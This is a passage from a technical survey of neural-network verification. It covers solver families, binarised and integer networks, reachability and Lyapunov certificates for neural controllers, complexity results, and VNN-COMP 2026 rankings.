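Complete clipping always left the fewest cases, but each one took longer. On lsnc it removed 96% of the cases but saved only 27% of the time, and on nn4sys it made verification slower. It helped more on harder problems. For one drone controller, α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days without clipping, but it took about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and about 22 with complete clipping. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues also added clipping to BICCOS, which raised the number of properties proved from 121 to 131 on cifar100 and from 138 to 144 on tinyimagenet. At most 168 properties could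 be true on cifar100 and 157 on tinyimagenet, so 37 and 13 remained undecided.

### How the solver families merged

In their review of related work, Li and colleagues sort complete verifiers into three groups: those that combine relaxations with branch and bound, those that refine zonotopes or star sets, and those that learn clauses. These groups now overlap considerably, as the tools in the 2026 competition show.

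| Tool | How it bounds each case | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds | branch and bound with cutting planes; MILP for smaller networks |
| vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets | branch and bound on a GPU; MILP |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks |
| NeuralSAT | bound propagation and linear programs | clause learning and restarts |
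| CORA | zonotopes | splits inputs and neurons together, in GPU batches |
| Bright | linear bounds | branch and bound; can pass cases to a MILP solver |

All six use abstract interpretation to bound individual cases, and they differ mostly in how they search over those cases. Their search techniques include clause learning, which comes from SAT solvers, and cutting planes, which come from MILP. Marabou and Hybrid MILP, in turn, both use bound propagation, a technique from abstract interpretation.

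It is therefore more useful to compare tools by what they split, what they learn from closed cases and whether they can use a GPU than by whether they use SMT, MILP or abstract interpretation. These techniques are also no longer confined to the groups that invented them. The verifier vibecheck, built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, combines most of them and came second in the competition.

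## Networks with binary or integer weights

Relaxations, neuron bounds and rounding errors arise because ordinary networks compute with real numbers. In a binarised neural network, every weight is −1 or 1 and every hidden neuron outputs 0 or 1. If the inputs are also bits, the network is a true/false function, which SAT solvers and BDDs can handle exactly. Engineers choose these networks mainly because their low memory and energy use suits small devices.

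### A neuron as a count

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, define a binarised neuron as one that outputs 1 exactly when

w₁·x₁ + … + wₙ·xₙ + b ≥ 0,

where each x is 0 or 1, each w is −1 or 1, and b is a whole number. This amounts to counting. Take a neuron with the condition x1 − x2 + x3 − 1 ≥ 0. Since −x2 equals (not x2) − 1, the condition becomes

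x1 + (not x2) + x3 ≥ 2,

so the neuron outputs 1 when at least two of "x1", "not x2" and "x3" are true. Every binarised neuron has this form, "at least k of these n conditions are true", known as a cardinality constraint. Most training methods also rescale each neuron's sum by real numbers (batch normalisation), but that only moves the threshold or reverses the inequality. The sum is always whole, so the threshold can be rounded to a whole number without changing any output.

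A BDD for the three-input neuron tests the conditions one at a time and stops once two are true or two are false.

| True so far | False so far | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | first condition |
| 1 | 0 | second condition |
| 0 | 1 | second condition |
| 1 | 1 | third condition |

That makes four decision nodes. In general, k true conditions or n − k + 1 false ones settle whether at least k of n are true, so the diagram needs one node for each pair of smaller true and false counts, or k(n − k + 1) nodes. A majority of 101 inputs needs 51 × 51 = 2,601 nodes, although the inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. Thresholds far from the middle need fewer nodes. For example, "at least 3 of 101" needs 297.

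Unequal weights can make the diagram much larger, because it may need a separate node for each running total, and i inputs can produce up to 2ⁱ totals. Small integer weights limit this growth. With 101 binary inputs and weights between −128 and 127, there are at most about 13,000 totals at each step, so 1.3 million nodes are always enough.

Stacking layers makes the problem worse, because a diagram that describes a second-layer neuron in terms of the network's inputs may need a node for every combination of counts in the first layer. If ten first-layer neurons feed the second-layer neuron and each has 50 possible counts, there are up to 10¹⁷ combinations.

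### SAT solvers that count

A SAT solver avoids this explosion because it looks for one violation instead of representing all of them. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues took this approach in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017), using extra variables to translate each count into ordinary clauses. According to Yang and colleagues, this translation can produce millions of variables and clauses for a network with only a few hundred neurons.

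*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) extends a SAT solver to work with the counts directly. The extended solver, MiniSatCS, counts the true and false conditions for each neuron. If the three-input neuron above must output 1 and one of its conditions is false, the other two must be true, and the solver sets them immediately. When it reaches a contradiction, it learns a clause in the usual way. The extension made verification more than 100 times faster than with the unmodified solver.

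Jia and Rinard round each pixel to a fixed scale before it enters the network, because pixel values are not binary. A pixel that may take the values 4, 5 or 6 becomes 4 + t1 + t2, where t1 and t2 are true/false variables. An extra clause allows t2 to be true only if t1 is, so each value has exactly one encoding.

The table compares their larger binarised network with a real-valued network of the same architecture, which earlier researchers had verified with MILP. "Robust" means that the network classifies the image correctly and the solver proved that no allowed change alters the answer. Times are averages per image.

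| Images and allowed distance | Binarised: time | Robust | Accuracy | Real-valued: time | Robust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 0.11 s | 91.7% | 97.5% | 157 s | 95.6% | 99.0% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 0.12 s | 77.6% | 96.4% | 204 s | 59.6% | 97.5% |
| Colour images, 2/255 | 0.18 s | 30.5% | 47.4% | 366 s | 41.4% | 61.4% |
| Colour images, 8/255 | 0.18 s | 22.6% | 35.0% | 422 s | 19.8% | 42.8% |

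The speedup would be smaller today. Most of the time for the real-valued networks went into preparing the MILP problem, including computing neuron bounds, which GPU bound propagation now does much faster. But the search itself was also at least 100 times faster for the binarised networks, and it never timed out. The binarised networks are less accurate, by 8 to 14 percentage points on colour images.

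Much of the speed comes from how the networks are trained. On a small digit classifier, Jia and Rinard compared two ways of choosing which connections to remove by setting their weights to zero. The standard method removed 81% of connections overall but only 16% in the first layer, and verification averaged 756 seconds per image. Their method removed 84% overall and at least 83% in every layer, and verification took 0.002 seconds. On the larger digit network, they also penalised high thresholds during training. The average threshold fell from 148 to 2.7 and the average solving time from about 2,400 seconds to 0.005 seconds, while accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%.

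Exact verification is especially useful for binarised networks because attacks on them can be weak. Most attacks follow the gradient, but the step functions in these networks have zero gradient almost everywhere, so the attacker has to use an approximation. One colour-image network classified 22.8% of images correctly under attack, but the solver showed that it was robust on only 11.1%.

The SAT encoding also makes it easy to verify several networks together. Jia and Rinard verified a pair of digit classifiers that rejects any image on which the two disagree. An attacker could fool the better classifier alone on 22.4% of images and the pair on 17.2%. Each query took about 0.003 seconds to solve.

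Yang and colleagues built similar counting into a newer SAT solver that also produces proofs. With a limit of 500 seconds each, the solver proved all 125 robustness properties in a test set of properties that hold, and a separate, formally verified program confirmed 124 of the proofs. The SAT solver CaDiCaL, which received the counts as ordinary clauses, proved 77 of the properties.

### How many inputs break the property

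Those 125 properties came from a set of 960. The other 835 were false, and for these a SAT solver can only report that a violation exists. The number of violations would be more useful, since a network that fails on three of a billion allowed inputs is very different from one that fails on a third of them.

A BDD makes it easy to count the inputs that make a neuron output 1. In the three-input diagram, we compute the share of inputs that lead to the output 1 at each node, working from the bottom up. At the third test, the share is 1/2. At the two nodes for the second test, it is 3/4 if the first condition was true and 1/4 if it was false. At the top, it is the average of these, 1/2, so four of the eight inputs make the neuron output 1. The computation visits each node once, however many inputs the diagram represents.

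The same diagram can answer further questions about the region, such as which violation changes the fewest bits, or whether some input bit has the same value in every violation. A SAT solver would need a new search for each question, so building the diagram is worthwhile when someone has many questions about one region and the diagram fits in memory.

Researchers have tried two ways to keep the binary decision diagram (BDD) small enough. Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019) build a diagram for only a limited region of inputs. Their program starts with a candidate diagram, uses a SAT solver to look for an input in the region for which the diagram and the network give different outputs, and uses that input to correct the diagram. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, translate whole blocks of the network into cardinality constraints and then into BDDs, which they use to measure the network's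 robustness and explain its decisions.

If no diagram fits, a SAT solver can estimate the number of violations. Yang and colleagues add random parity constraints, each requiring an odd (or even) number of randomly chosen variables to be true. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining violations. Once few enough remain, the solver lists them all, and the method scales their number back up. For example, if 40 violations remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 40 × 2¹⁰, or about 41,000.

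With the tested settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% probability. This guarantee is weaker than a BDD's exact count, but it can be obtained more often. The tool estimated the number of violations for 868 of the 960 problems, while Ganak, an exact counter that works on clauses, finished 424. A version that also writes certificates produced fully checked estimates for 827 problems, compared with 41 for the earlier clause-based method.

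### The traffic-sign benchmark

VNN-COMP includes three road-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, almost all of them binary. The most accurate recognises 96.5% of German signs and has 2,368 real-valued parameters from batch normalisation. The only fully binary one recognises 81.5%. The benchmark's 45 properties cover three images per network and five limits on how much each pixel value may change (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15). A property holds if the network's answer stays the same for every change within the limit.

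No tool proved any of the 45 properties in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. With a limit of 480 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN found 36 violations, vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. At most nine of the properties could therefore have been proved, and α,β-CROWN left all nine undecided.

One likely reason is that bound propagation works poorly on discontinuous functions. If a ReLU's input lies between −0.01 and 0.01, its output lies between 0 and 0.01, so a narrow range stays narrow. A binarised neuron with the same input range can output either 0 or 1, so every unstable neuron passes its full output range on to the next layer.

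Neither MiniSatCS nor Yang and colleagues' solver entered the competition, so the benchmark does not show whether a specialised SAT solver would do better. The size of the traffic-sign networks alone should not rule out using one, since Jia and Rinard's larger colour-image network has about 2.5 million weights, judging by the layer sizes they give. However, that network was easier to verify because its training reduced around 90% of the weights to zero and kept the thresholds low, and the traffic-sign networks were probably not trained this way.

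### Integer weights

Many compressed networks use integers of four or eight bits instead of single bits. If only the weights are integers and the neurons still output 0 or 1, each neuron compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as in 3·x1 − 3·x2 + 2·x3 ≥ 1. Pseudo-Boolean solvers accept these constraints directly. At the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), the best single-core solver settled 399 of 492 yes-or-no problems within an hour each. The best solver that writes proofs settled 392, and a checker confirmed 244 of its 249 "unsat" answers. The competition is not about neural networks, but it shows that pseudo-Boolean solvers work well in general.

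When the neurons also output integers, a bit-exact encoding can reproduce the deployed computation, including its rounding and overflow. Engineers write it in the SMT theory of bit-vectors, whose variables are binary numbers of fixed width. The solver typically expands every addition and multiplication into a logic circuit, which it passes to a SAT solver. This expansion produces large formulas. A neuron with 1,000 eight-bit inputs and eight-bit weights adds up 1,000 products of 16 bits each, so its sum can need 26 bits. The additions alone take roughly 26,000 one-bit adders, whereas a binarised neuron only needs a single count.

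Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) proved that bit-exact verification is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though possibly in an enormous amount of time. Researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than anything in NP, the class that contains ReLU verification over real numbers. So rounding a network to integers does not necessarily make it easier to verify, even though it leaves finitely many possible inputs.

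The result matters less for a network with a fixed bit width of eight. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network, so the fixed-width problem is in NP. The practical obstacle is the size of the formula.

MILP can also encode rounding z down, using an integer variable q with q ≤ z < q + 1. However, the solver's own rounding errors can produce the wrong q when z is very close to an integer, which undermines the main reason for a bit-exact proof. Abstract interpretation can also handle rounding, and PyRAT, for example, supports the floor function. But rounding makes the bounds looser, as any jump does.

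### Low-bit language models

Yang and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to binarised language models and to the integer formats used to run language models on phones. Storing a model in fewer bits does not by itself make it practical to verify. Most low-bit language models compress the weights much more than the activations, which typically stay at 8 or 16 bits. Their neurons therefore do not compute simple counts, and a solver has to handle the large circuits described above.

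Attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other, multiplies activations by other activations, so both factors depend on the input. The image classifiers in this section do not have this difficulty. Bryant's result on integer multiplication applies here, so no order of tests keeps the BDD small. Large multiplication circuits are also hard for SAT solvers.

Size is also an obstacle. Even a small language model, with a billion parameters, has about 400 times as many weights as Jia and Rinard's largest network had before training removed 90% of them. To use this approach on language models, someone would probably have to design one for the solver from the start, with binary activations, few connections, low thresholds and a replacement for attention. Jia and Rinard's colour-image results suggest that such a model could lose a lot of accuracy.

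## Neural controllers in a feedback loop

A proof about a single pass through a network does not show that a feedback loop is safe. Like the braking network in the first section, a controller can produce an acceptable output for every input and still bring its machine into a dangerous state.

Take a system whose state x is its distance from a target at 0. Left alone, it drifts away, and x grows by half at each step. The controller adds a correction u, which can't exceed 1 in either direction:

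next x = 1.5·x + u, where u = −x, cut off at −1 and 1.

Two ReLUs are enough to compute this u. A verifier could prove that the controller pushes towards the target for every input, but beyond x = 2 its strongest push is weaker than the drift. A system that starts at x = 2.1 moves to 2.15, then to 2.225, and passes 3 on the sixth step.

One way to prove that a loop is safe is to compute every state the system can reach within some period. The other is to find a certificate function, a function of the state whose values show that the system will always stay safe.

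### Computing the reachable states

A reachability tool starts with a set of initial states. It bounds the network's output over that set, bounds where the system can go before the next output, and repeats from the resulting set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe from those initial states up to the last step computed.

Each computed set is usually a little too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set, so the errors build up. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1 in the example. Interval arithmetic puts u between −1 and 1, and so puts the next x between −2.5 and 2.5. The computed range then grows to ±4.75 and ±8.125 in the following two steps. Over the same three steps, the true range shrinks toward zero, from ±0.5 to ±0.25 to ±0.125.

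The intervals are too wide because they treat x and u as independent. A method that keeps the relation u = −x gets next x = 0.5·x, which is exact. Tools are therefore designed to preserve such relations. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes by letting the shared variables multiply each other. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models, which describe the system's motion as a polynomial plus an error interval. Tools can also split the initial set into smaller pieces and follow each one separately.

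### The ARCH-COMP competition

Developers of these tools compare them every year at ARCH-COMP, a "friendly competition" that does not rank its entrants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round for neural controllers, in which four tools tried 12 benchmarks. The table shows some of the harder benchmarks and one easy one. It leaves out the fourth tool, immrax, which solved a different version of the benchmarks.

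| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Quadrotor (drone with four rotors) | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
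| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | – | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | smaller initial set only, 227 s | unknown | – |

For each of the other benchmarks, at least one tool either proved the specification or found a violation. For one aircraft benchmark, the tools simplified the problem by fixing how the pilot responds to each advisory. Violations were usually quick to find, because a single run that breaks the specification is enough to disprove it. The airplane model has 12 state variables, and three tools showed in under seven seconds that its controller violates the specification.

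Cart-pole, in which a cart balances a pole, remains unproven for the full initial set. CORA proved it only after shrinking each side of the set to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail because of this high frequency.

They blame the docking failure on the specification, which limits speed by a nonlinear function of distance, but that is probably only part of the reason. In CORA's analysis, the reachable set explodes even though simulated runs look stable, and JuliaReach can prove the same specification if the range of initial velocities is halved.

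Training affected how hard the two navigation controllers were to verify. They have the same architecture, but the standard one was trained on single points and the robust one on sets of states. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and only 25 for the robust one.

The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, although in the benchmarks the controller acts only at fixed intervals. The single-pendulum controller violates its specification when it reacts continuously, but the other three tools proved that the same network is safe when it acts every 0.05 seconds. A proof about a feedback loop therefore depends on the controller's timing as well as its weights.

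Progress since 2025 has been in speed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with the same 12 benchmarks and five tools, one of which, NNV, did not return. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the other four settled essentially the same problems as before. JuliaReach sped up the most, after its developers reworked its Taylor-model libraries. Its time fell from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum and from 232 seconds to 66 on one oscillating-cart problem. The other three tools took about as long as in 2025.

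### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A certificate avoids the build-up of errors because checking it involves only one step from each state. The best-known kind, a Lyapunov function V, works like a measure of energy that keeps falling until the system comes to rest at its target. With the target at 0, it must satisfy

V(0) = 0,
V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region,
V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for every x in the region,

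where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the region consists of all states with V(x) below some level ρ, the system can't leave it, because V never rises. It must also converge to the target. Every state from which the system converges belongs to its region of attraction, and the certified region is a part of that.

With V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.1, the third condition holds in the example when |x| is at most 1, because the next state is half as far from the target. When x is above 1, the condition becomes 1.5·x − 1 ≤ 0.9·x, which is true up to x = 1.67. The same holds on the negative side, so V certifies every state less than 1.67 from the target. The true region of attraction extends to 2, and a smaller κ would bring the certified region closer to that limit.

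A barrier function B proves only that the system stays out of danger. It must satisfy

B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state,
B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,
if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next x) ≤ 0.

Suppose the system starts within 1 of the target and anything beyond 3 is unsafe. Then B(x) = |x| − 2 is a valid barrier certificate, because if |x| is at most 2, the next distance is at most 1.5·2 − 1 = 2. The set where B is at most zero plays the same role as the winning region of a finite-state safety game. The proof guarantees safety at every future step but not convergence, since a system at exactly x = 2 stays there.

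### Training against counterexamples

The usual way to find the certificate is counterexample-guided synthesis, which trains the controller and the certificate together on sample states, then uses a solver to search for a state that violates the conditions. If there is none, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the method adds the violating state to the training data, retrains and repeats the search.

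A run on the example might begin with the controller u = −0.4·x, which gives next x = 1.1·x. The solver returns x = 1, where V rises from 1 to 1.1. Retraining strengthens the controller to u = −x. If the solver then searches all states up to 3, it might return x = 2.5, where the next x is 2.75. Retraining cannot remove this violation, because u is already at its limit.

Earlier methods ran into exactly this trouble. They required V to fall everywhere in a chosen box, including places from which no controller could recover. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, changed the condition so that each state in the box must satisfy one of two requirements:

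V falls fast enough and the next state is still in the box, or V(x) ≥ ρ.

States outside the certified region now satisfy the condition automatically. With ρ = 1.6, the state x = 2.5 is no longer a violation. On a two-dimensional quadrotor model, training under the old condition never eliminated all counterexamples, but training under the new one led to a proof.

The new condition can also certify more of the box. In one of the paper's examples, a controller shrinks both coordinates by 10% at each step, and V is the squared distance from the target. The old method certifies only the largest circle inside a square box, about 79% of the box's area, while the new one certifies the whole square.

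Variants of this loop remain in use. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) first uses counterexamples to find a working controller and a candidate Lyapunov function, then refines both to enlarge the region of attraction.

### Three solvers on the Lyapunov task

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, used dReal, an SMT solver for real arithmetic that also accepts functions such as sine and tanh. They work in continuous time, so V must have a negative rate of change instead of falling at each step. V must therefore be smooth, so their networks use tanh instead of ReLU. Their trained controllers were almost always linear, so usually only the certificate was a neural network.

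No algorithm can settle every question about such functions exactly. dReal therefore allows a tolerance δ, which makes the problem decidable, according to *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025). If dReal returns "unsat", there is no violation. Its other result means only that some state satisfies a slightly loosened version of the query.

The tolerance can produce false counterexamples, which are harmless as extra training data but can keep the loop from finishing. In the example, |x| falls by only 0.005 in the step from x = 0.01. A solver with δ = 0.01 may report this step as a violation, however good the controller is. Chang and colleagues therefore exclude a tiny ball around the target from the proof.

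*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) uses MILP. The controller, certificate and system model are all networks with leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fraction of a negative input instead of returning zero. The solver computes the largest violation of each condition, so it returns the worst counterexample as well as others it finds during the search.

However, the proof applies only to a network that approximates the system. For a three-dimensional quadrotor, the approximation was fairly rough, and a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. In simulations with the original equations, V sometimes rose, although the drone always reached its target.

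Yang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, which handles the system's equations directly, including sines and cosines. During training they looked for counterexamples with fast gradient-based attacks, and they ran the verifier only afterward. They also dealt with controllers that receive sensor readings instead of the true state. For these controllers, a second network estimates the state, and the proof must cover every possible estimation error, which doubles the number of state variables.

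| Solver | System | State variables | Networks | Time | Where the conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dReal | Pendulum | 2 | tanh certificate | 26 s training, 0.6 s checking | within 6 of the target |
| dReal | Two-link robot | 4 | tanh certificate | 6,000 s training, 458 s checking | within 0.5 of the target |
| MILP | Pendulum | 2 | 30 neurons | up to 3 hours in all | any angle, speeds up to 5 |
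| MILP | 2D quadrotor | 6 | 48 neurons | 1 day in all | a box with tilts up to 90° |
| MILP | 3D quadrotor | 12 | 80 neurons | 66 hours in all | a relatively small box |
| α,β-CROWN | Pendulum | 2 | 72 neurons | 33 s checking | 41% of the box |
| α,β-CROWN | 2D quadrotor | 6 | 16 neurons | 1.1 hours checking | 0.1% of the box |
| α,β-CROWN | 2D quadrotor, sensor readings | 8 | 32 neurons | 8.9 hours checking | 0.0007% of the box |

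(Chang and colleagues print no unit for their times, which are presumably in seconds.)

These rows are hard to compare. The MILP times include training, while the α,β-CROWN times cover only the final check. The percentages refer to certified regions of attraction, but the dReal and MILP rows give the area where the conditions hold. The region of attraction is only the part of that area that the system can't leave. For the two-link robot, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

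Motor strength also matters. In the usual pendulum test, the controller may apply about eight times the largest torque that gravity can exert. Yang and colleagues allowed only a third of gravity's largest torque when the controller relied on sensor readings.

The fairest comparison comes from running two verifiers on the same models. Yang and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on four models produced by DITL, an earlier MILP-based method. α,β-CROWN was slightly slower than DITL on the pendulum (11 seconds against 8), but faster on a four-variable cart-pole (129 against 448) and a six-variable aircraft model (217 against 1,935). Yang and colleagues also found that DITL's code had skipped part of the aircraft's box. After DITL's developers fixed the error, training no longer succeeded on that system.

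Bound propagation looks like the best choice once a system has four or more state variables. MILP is still an option when the system itself is piecewise linear, because it can then model the system exactly. dReal remains useful for small systems with smooth equations. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), it certified a neural controller for a system with three state variables, where the task was to hold an iron ball at a fixed height.

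### Bringing the verifier into training

A controller that survives every attack may still be slow to verify because its training did not tighten the verifier's bounds. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces CT-BaB to address this. CT-BaB divides the box into subregions, computes a bound on the violation in each, and trains the networks to lower those bounds. It splits subregions that remain unproved in two. After training, α,β-CROWN starts from these subregions instead of the whole box.

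For the six-variable quadrotor, this cut verification time from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and made the certified region 16 times larger. With only sensor readings, it cut the time from 8.9 to 0.8 hours and made the region 164 times larger. Reusing the subregions was essential in that case, because the verifier had not finished after 12 hours when it started from the whole box.

Training alone took up to two hours and was often slower than with Yang and colleagues' method. But for the largest system, training and verification together took less time than with their method.

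### Why the number of state variables matters most

Shi and colleagues' results also show how quickly the work grows. Each percentage in this table is the certified volume divided by the box's volume.

| System | State variables | Subregions after training | Further cases in verification | Time | Share of box certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 68,686 | 12 | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 3.8 million | 17,940 | 2.7 s | 8% |
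| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 29 million | 154 million | 49 s | 1% |
| 2D quadrotor, sensor readings | 8 | 20 million | 2.7 billion | 0.8 hours | 0.1% |

A Lyapunov condition must hold over a wide region. Bounds over a region that wide are loose, so the verifier splits it along each state variable. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of variables, as it can with the grids used to build shields. Branch and bound reduces the work by splitting only where needed, but the growth is still steep. The falling share of the box is partly due to geometry, since even the largest ball that fits in an eight-dimensional cube fills less than 2% of it.

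In local robustness problems, by contrast, an image may give the network thousands of inputs, but each varies only slightly, so a verifier can split neurons instead of input ranges.

Network size has a milder effect. A larger network makes each case slower to bound but does not necessarily multiply the number of cases. Yang and colleagues' pendulum networks have 72 neurons and took 33 seconds to verify, while their six-variable quadrotor controller has only 16 neurons and took 120 times as long. Size matters more for MILP, where each extra neuron can add a binary variable, and Dai and colleagues name this as their main bottleneck. A larger network can also compute a more irregular function, which needs more splits.

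Two benchmarks from the yearly network-verification competition show the same pattern. The cersyve benchmark contains safety certificates for small control systems, and LSNC contains Lyapunov certificates. Their systems have two to six state variables, and their networks have 275 to about 4,000 parameters, far fewer than an ACAS Xu network. Yet in the clipping experiments described earlier, α,β-CROWN without clipping needed about 20 times as many cases for a set of Lyapunov problems as for ACAS Xu.

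Ladner and colleagues explain that the LSNC-ReLU version replaces the equations of a 2D quadrotor with a shallow ReLU network. This lets tools that support only ReLUs take part, but their proofs apply to that network rather than to the original equations, as in Dai and colleagues' work. Each query covers the states for which V lies between two values.

Verification can still be feasible when a controller reads camera images. Every pixel is an input, but the pixels depend on the state, so a model of the camera can take their place. Another of the competition's benchmarks does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. A generative network turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two variables for changes in the surroundings, into an image, which the controller reads. The combined network has only four inputs. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so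 someone must still show that these include the images the real camera will produce.

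## Estimating whether a network is within a solver's reach

Competition results and short trial runs are usually better than complexity theory for estimating whether a solver can handle a given network. No formula predicts how long the solver will need, and complexity theory describes the hardest network of each size, which may be very different from the one a team has trained.

### The worst case

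Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violation is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and here it can check a counterexample by running the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast algorithm for one could be used to solve them all quickly. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and every known complete verifier takes exponential time on some networks.

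The proof turns logic formulas into networks. The starting point is 3-SAT, which asks whether a list of clauses, each with three conditions joined by "or", can all be true at once. Take the clause "a, or not b, or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron per clause, the formula can be true exactly when some input makes all of these neurons output 0. The inputs are real numbers, so the network must also exclude values such as 0.5. For each variable x between 0 and 1, the expression ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so two more neurons are enough. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

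One benchmark in the 2026 competition, SAT ReLU, consists of 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, which its proposer converted in this way. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved them all. These formulas were not hard, which is consistent with the theory because NP-completeness implies only that some formulas are.

Synthesis from full temporal logic is harder. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that it is complete for doubly exponential time, so the time for the worst formulas of length n grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. No algorithm can avoid doubly exponential growth on these formulas, whether or not P equals NP. But engineers rarely write such formulas, so SemML 2.0 was able to decide 1,412 of 1,585 competition problems within half an hour each.

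### What the refuted hypothesis changes

NP-completeness does not establish how slow the worst case must be. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is more specific, stating that 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(c·n) in the worst case for some constant c > 0. Since the construction above needs only one neuron per clause and two per variable, the hypothesis implies that worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

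In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The algorithm's running time is a polynomial multiplied by

2^(O(n·log log n / √(log n))),

whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm that does the same job. Both count the solutions as well as deciding whether there are any.

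Hardness arguments that assumed the hypothesis, including the one about neurons, have lost their support, though their conclusions may still be true. P versus NP remains open, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks could still exist, but there is no reason to expect one.

The new algorithms also don't carry over to every problem in NP. Fortnow points out that they give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Network verification has the same problem, because using a SAT algorithm on a network requires translating the network into a formula, the reverse of what the hardness proof does. Encoding the network's weighted sums as clauses takes far more variables than there are neurons.

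OpenAI's algorithms also will not speed up SAT solving in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the best version is an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer can hold a formula large enough to avoid exhaustive search. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the approach will never beat conflict-driven clause learning.

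### The 2026 competition results

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Each instance pairs one network with one property. The table gives the final ranking of the thirteen tools. The last column comes from the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues.

| Tool | Score | Proved | Violations found | Machine | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | GPU | 1 |
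| vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | GPU | – |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | GPU | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | GPU | 2 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | GPU | 5 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | GPU | 4 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | GPU | – |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | GPU | – |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | CPU | – |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | GPU | – |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | CPU | 6 |
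| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 (unsound method) | 355 | CPU | 7 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | – | GPU | – |

The scores are a poor guide to how much a tool can verify. On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 and the others get a proportion of that, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. The best tool gets 100 even when it solves little, as α,β-CROWN did on the traffic-sign networks without proving any property. The penalty for wrong answers is so large that NeuralSAT scored zero on a benchmark where it had settled 89% of the instances.

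The number of proofs is more informative, especially when compared with SuperSimple's. SuperSimple reached 27% of the leader's total using only linear bounds, with no case splitting and no GPU.

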